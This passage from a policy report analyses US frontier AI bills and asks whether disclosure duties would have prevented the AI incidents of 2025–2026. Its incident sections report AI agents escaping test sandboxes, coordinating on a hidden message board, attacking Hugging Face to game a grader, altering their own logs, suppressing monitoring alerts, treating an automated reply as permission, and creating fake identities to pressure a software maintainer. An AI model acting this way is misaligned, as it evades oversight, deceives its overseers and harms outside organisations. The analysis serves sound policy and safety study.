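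Private verifiers are harder for a president to control, but the developers pay them. The FRONTIER Act tries to counteract this by letting the government revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. That would give verifiers a reason not to overlook flaws, but only if officials were willing to close one of the few organisations able to do the job.

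Khan suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself instead of building a private industry for them. Government reviewers could more easily use classified evidence. But they would also answer to an administration that might favour some developers, so the limits and court review in Anthropic's framework would matter more.

A more basic objection is that measurement is poor. Khan notes that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Even defining a reportable incident can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents it covered.

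Mistakes cost more when a review can block a model. Suppose 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and a review flags 60% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. It flags three dangerous models and nine or ten harmless ones, so about three-quarters of its alarms are false. If each false alarm blocks a model for 45 days at $10 million a day, ten of them cost $4.5 billion. That might still be worth it if each of the three dangerous models had a 5% chance of doing $50 billion in damage, for a total expected loss of $7.5 billion. With worse tests or less dangerous models, the blocks would do more harm than good.

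These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. That uncertainty is a reason to start with advisory reviews, as OpenAI proposes, to record how often they are right, and to make any block on a release expire quickly. It is a weak reason to let a release go ahead when an evaluator can demonstrate a working attack, because a demonstrated attack is unlikely to be a false alarm.

### Pre-emption of state law

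A federal law can pre-empt, or override, state laws. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and its sponsors aimed the clause at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Developers would have one set of rules instead of several. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children.

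Pre-emption could leave a gap between the old state rules and the new federal ones. Large developers would have a year after the FRONTIER Act became law to publish their safety policies and arrange their first audits. If pre-emption took effect immediately, companies could spend that year with fewer duties than they have now. OpenAI's blueprint would also pre-empt state rules, and Khan warns that Congress could easily enact pre-emption before CAISI had working evaluations. Congress could avoid the gap by letting each state duty lapse only when its federal replacement is in operation.

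Anthropic wrote in June that Congress should leave state laws alone unless it passed a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Anthropic's October draft would override certain state laws, but Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by CNA, considered the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the override clause to make clearer that states keep a role in areas such as setting standards for evaluators.

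### Models nobody can recall

Once a model's weights are published, an emergency order can make the developer take down its own copy but can't retrieve the copies other people have made. Khan adds that the developer can't see what people do with those copies, so a duty to report incidents does little for open-weight models.

Reviewing open-weight models after release, or having the power to restrict them once deployed, is therefore almost useless. Reviewers have to examine these models before release and assume that someone will remove the safeguards. Automatic permission after a missed deadline is also much riskier for open-weight models. If the agency finishes its review of a hosted model two weeks late, the developer can still withdraw the model, but with an open-weight model the finding arrives too late to help. The simplest response would be to permit release by default when the review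 of a hosted model is late, and to refuse it when the model is open-weight.

Developers of open models would reasonably complain that this puts them at a disadvantage. It also wouldn't stop a foreign company from publishing weights that Americans can download. Gottheimer's separate bill would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and out of software that agencies buy, but private users could still run them.

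### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals was law at the start of December 2026. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July; *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for the committee to add language on keeping models contained and vote on the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing. He said the House could then combine the bill with related ones and vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

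The American AI Security Act went to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees in November. Anthropic's bill was still a private draft early that month, and OpenAI's blueprint is a policy paper that Congress would have to turn into legislation. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar came close to proposing their own bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold, according to Punchbowl's sources, cited in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill*. One disagreement was over giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions.

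Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that it is still unclear what the new majority's AI legislation will look like. The FRONTIER Act's terms on pre-emption may change most. LawAI describes pre-emption as Trahan's concession in the broader draft that preceded the Act. Mowshowitz argued in October that supporters of stricter rules should not accept that compromise just before the balance of power shifted.

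## Whether disclosure would have prevented the surprises of 2025 and 2026

Support in Congress for mandatory reviews grew in 2026 after AI models broke into real organisations. Most of those break-ins happened while developers were training or testing the models, so a duty to disclose before release would probably not have stopped them. Tests did give early warning of what several other models could do. Any judgement about what a disclosure duty would have changed is an inference.

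### An update that some testers doubted

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The following month, OpenAI said that its standard tests had gone well and that the small group of users who tried the update had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and it trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' unease. It had expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance, so outsiders didn't know about these doubts.

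OpenAI mainly missed the danger, which a test for sycophancy would probably have exposed. But the testers' unease was a weak warning, and OpenAI did not disclose it.

A disclosure duty would probably not have changed the outcome. OpenAI would have handed over good test results, and a summary of results can easily leave out a tester's vague discomfort. Today's American state laws wouldn't have helped either, because sycophancy doesn't meet their definition of a catastrophic risk. If a law had required developers to report their testers' objections along with the scores, an outside evaluator who read them might have asked why nobody had tested for sycophancy. An outside review would have taken time, though, and OpenAI had planned a routine update.

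### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and held it back from general release because of its hacking skills. According to Epoch AI, the company also launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software.

The UK's AISI tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, and did so in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

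The simulated network had no active defenders, and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The model failed to complete Cooling Tower, a second simulation that includes industrial equipment.

Anthropic's warnings also advertised its product, so it was useful that AISI's tests independently confirmed the skill was real. Epoch AI describes sceptics who thought the company was exaggerating. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. The comparison is fair, but it may mean that both models were dangerous.

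Nothing about this case surprised people who had read the published evidence. A disclosure duty would probably have changed little, since Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the danger and restricted the model. AISI published its results after the announcement, so they supported Anthropic's decision but didn't prompt it, although the company may have seen some of them earlier. A duty would matter more for a developer that wanted to sell a similar model to everyone.

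The results also went out of date quickly. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three about a month earlier. The increase could be partly luck, but the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. If the law had required a single report at launch, officials would have been relying on an outdated figure by mid-May.

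### GPT-6 Astra before and after its release

After its own investigation, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills Critical, the company's highest level of danger. OpenAI reported in its account of the path to release that Astra had broken out of a web browser's protections and taken control of the underlying computer. The security firm Irregular also tested the model, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a large improvement on easy, medium and hard tasks but no success in the hardest category.

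AISI had access to Astra before release and studied what it would do without permission. Astra completed simulated supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, both earlier OpenAI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers.

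Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked other systems.

OpenAI reached a more reassuring conclusion from its own tests, in which Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that about 0.06% of Astra's tasks raised a serious flag in OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, but that Astra raised more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

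OpenAI's and AISI's results can both be right. Ordinary programming rarely gives a model a reason to attack anyone, while AISI gave Astra a hacking task and the opportunity to go too far. OpenAI's figure is more relevant to a company that wants Astra to tidy up its code, and AISI's to one that wants it to test network security. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to note that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

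AISI found this behaviour before the release, but OpenAI released Astra anyway, relying on safeguards that AISI had switched off for the tests. A disclosure duty would probably have added little to AISI's existing access, though it might have made the details public sooner. AISI published its own account on 28 September, 25 days after the release began, but part of the finding was public earlier that month.

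The tests before release did not settle how well Astra could attack a properly defended network. AISI spent five months building one, called Zero Energy, and published its results on 1 December. GPT-6 Astra broke into the network in every run it completed, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Sol always failed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

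Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that each success typically cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The test network had automated defences but no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Even so, GPT-6 Astra had been out for almost three months before the public learned how it performed against such a network.

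This was a missed danger, although OpenAI's Critical rating had already given people reason to expect something like it. A disclosure duty couldn't have produced the result in September, because AISI hadn't published it and OpenAI had no such result to disclose.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October 2026, but dropped the release after internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope or for telling users accurately what it had done, according to Eastern Eye.

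In this case the developer looked for a problem, found it and acted without being forced to by outsiders, so customers never faced a surprise. A disclosure duty would probably not have changed the decision, although the prospect of publishing poor results might have strengthened the position of staff who wanted to wait. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny that autumn, and a company that nobody was watching might have released the same model.

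Without a release, the American state laws don't require a transparency report, so the public has Jain's explanation but not the scores behind it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent here is a copy of a model that works through a task in many steps. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

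The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news article about the company's longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One agent left a note for others in a shared software service | No recorded response |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through that service | In late May, one team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access |
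| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator rights over the service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents made the service fail | OpenAI cut off their access, repaired the service and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new message board and attacked Hugging Face | No recorded response |
| 13–19 July | Agents broke into part of OpenAI's own network | An alert on 19 July led to an investigation |

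Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day. The managers who dealt with the failed service in early July hadn't known about the message board or understood its importance. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

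*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, some after recognising that it was outside their task.

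The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to find the answers, which they had already worked out how to generate. They believed that the program would also check whether they had solved each task in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

Agents also found a way to make their records show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found small instances of this in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that Wijk called the work of the AI tools that helped with the analysis "very credulous", because the agents' reasoning often swayed the tools.

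OpenAI limited the inquiry to events from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning in late May and OpenAI's own handling of the incident. The investigators also acknowledged a conflict of interest. They knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

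Outsiders had already seen signs of the same general problem. METR's review of internal models at four companies, published in May, described 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that some of the agents had escaped their test environments or tried to hide what they had done. In June, METR had reported how often Sol cheated. But people outside OpenAI had no public account of the message board or the alert on 27 June.

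The intrusion was mainly out of scope, because it happened during development and no release was planned for the main model. It was also partly missed, because OpenAI hadn't looked closely enough for a pattern that was in its training records before the attack. When it searched those records afterwards, it found that agents had increasingly probed forbidden parts of their environment during one training run, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it.

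A duty to disclose before release would almost certainly not have prevented the attack, because nothing would have triggered that duty for the research model. Testing a finished product might not have exposed the behaviour either. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into computer systems could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

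Faster incident reporting would have had a better chance of preventing the attack. If California had treated the alert of 27 June as a reportable incident, OpenAI would have had until 12 July to report it, when the attack was already under way. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have fallen on 30 June, 11 days before the main attack. But neither state's law would clearly have covered the alert, because nobody had been hurt and staff didn't yet understand what they were seeing. An official would also have had to read the report and persuade OpenAI to stop testing within those 11 days.

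An embedded evaluator might have noticed the message board in May and told the right people. That is the most plausible way an outsider could have prevented the attack. But a team at OpenAI did notice the board, and its warning still didn't reach the managers who needed it.

### When the test reaches the real world

Anthropic found similar breaches in its own records. At the end of July it disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. A configuration mistake had left an outside firm's test environment, which should have been isolated, connected to the open internet. Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches went back to April.

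After the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Google's misconfigured evaluations led to breaches as well. All of these dangers were out of scope because the harm came through a connection that the tests were meant to exclude.

A duty to disclose test results before release would not have prevented the breaches, because the testing itself had already caused them. It might have led to more tests in the same faulty environments. Publicity about the Hugging Face case probably helped uncover the later ones by giving other companies a reason to look through old records. If so, reporting incidents quickly is useful even when it is too late to help the first victim.

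AISI then had an incident of its own between 25 and 28 July, when agents in one of its hacking tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the person in charge, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

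Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21%) involved unauthorised action, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The true rates are very uncertain because the runs weren't independent. One agent left instructions and accounts online, and later agents found and used them.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to see what a capable attacker could do. It had no live monitoring designed for the test. A general security alert revealed the problem on the fourth day, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour.

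The first of these actions came four days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack. AISI is one of the most capable evaluators in the world and had every reason to read that announcement, but it didn't close the internet connection in time. AISI wrote that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. People can learn from disclosure that an arrangement is dangerous, but they still have to check their own systems for it and change it.

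Both AISI and OpenAI had also given agents tasks that seemed to have no honest solution. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of AISI's instructions wrongly led agents to believe they had to go beyond the intended task. Checking that each task is solvable would remove some of the pressure to cheat, but some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed.

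AISI now plans to justify internet access case by case and to monitor tests as they run. Tighter controls could make its results less realistic, since a real attacker can go online. Irregular, the firm whose faulty environment let an OpenAI model attack a real website, says the incidents show a need for more rigorous and carefully controlled testing, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*. Irregular sells such testing, but it is probably right that less testing would leave people knowing less about models that will be released anyway.

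AISI's incident also led to a better test of Astra, using simulations that covered the same kind of supply-chain attack Mythos 5 had attempted. AISI concluded that information from earlier incidents is valuable for assessing new models, but that evaluators still need ways to find failures no previous model has shown.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In late September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent opened public and non-public files. California's attorney general later alleged that OpenAI's models had accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. OpenAI reported the Medicare access weeks after learning of it.

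No test before release would have covered the break-in. After OpenAI learned of it, the company also withheld the information from Australia for a time. Part of that delay may have been innocent, since a company needs time to establish what its agents did, but the Australian authorities couldn't check or repair their systems until they were told.

A disclosure duty tied to a release would probably have made no difference to the Hugging Face attack. A duty to notify victims within a few days would have brought news of the attack much earlier, but wouldn't have prevented it. California's incident reports go to state officials, not to the affected organisation. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who wants compulsory reporting of containment failures, told The Indian Express that he couldn't know whether the attack was unprecedented, because reporting such incidents was still voluntary.

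### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing, without adequate safeguards, models it knew to be dangerous. He considers the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

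The suit alleges unfair business practices and public nuisance but makes no direct claim under the state's AI disclosure law. Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be only $200,000 per defendant, so the court orders would matter much more to OpenAI than the fines.

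The complaint says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are incidents the company itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also alleges that nobody can know the full extent of the violations because OpenAI hasn't been open enough.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the detailed reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

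The complaint draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. If candid reports become evidence in lawsuits, other developers may write less candid ones or look less hard for incidents. But a state can hardly promise to ignore what companies admit. Protecting prompt reports from some penalties, while still punishing the underlying conduct, would partly reduce the conflict between encouraging candor and enforcing the law.

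### The cases by kind of surprise

| Kind of surprise | Case | What outsiders had been shown beforehand | Would a duty to disclose before release have changed the outcome? (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, with a weak warning withheld | GPT-4o's flattery | Nothing about the testers' doubts | Probably not |
| Missed | GPT-6 Astra's success against a well-defended network | OpenAI's Critical rating and results from easier tests | No |
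| Out of scope, partly missed | Hugging Face intrusion | Reports of similar behaviour, but not OpenAI's own warnings | Almost certainly not |
| Out of scope | Breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google | Nothing about the breaches | No |
| Out of scope | AISI's own incident | OpenAI's announcement four days earlier | No |
| Out of scope, then withheld | Medicare portal | Nothing until weeks after OpenAI knew | No, but a duty to notify victims would have helped |
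| No surprise | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's warnings and AISI's results | Very little |
| No surprise | GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks | AISI had the model before release | Perhaps earlier publication |
| No surprise | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's brief explanation | Probably not |

Several of the dangers appeared before any release, so a law that applies only from launch can't address them. Company practice has also neglected this period. OpenAI said only after the Hugging Face attack that it would run its safety benchmarks on models it doesn't plan to release. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview had also described earlier versions of the model escaping a restricted environment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic disclosed this at launch, after its own systems had already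 been exposed to the danger.

Testing itself also caused or nearly caused harm. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. A law that makes more organisations test dangerous models therefore needs to set standards for containing them. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on its network, but a small evaluator that enters the market to meet the demand created by the law may not have such a team.

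These cases are too few to show how often disclosure works, and they include only those that became public. Reporters cover attacks on real companies but seldom learn when a test leads a developer to fix a model quietly. Dangers that developers have kept hidden are also missing. OpenAI appears in most rows partly because of what its agents did and partly because it published long accounts of their actions.

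No case in the table mainly involves a masked danger, although the altered records in the Hugging Face case come close. This is only weak evidence that masked dangers are rare, because a model that behaves well whenever someone tests it would have given nobody a reason to report an incident.
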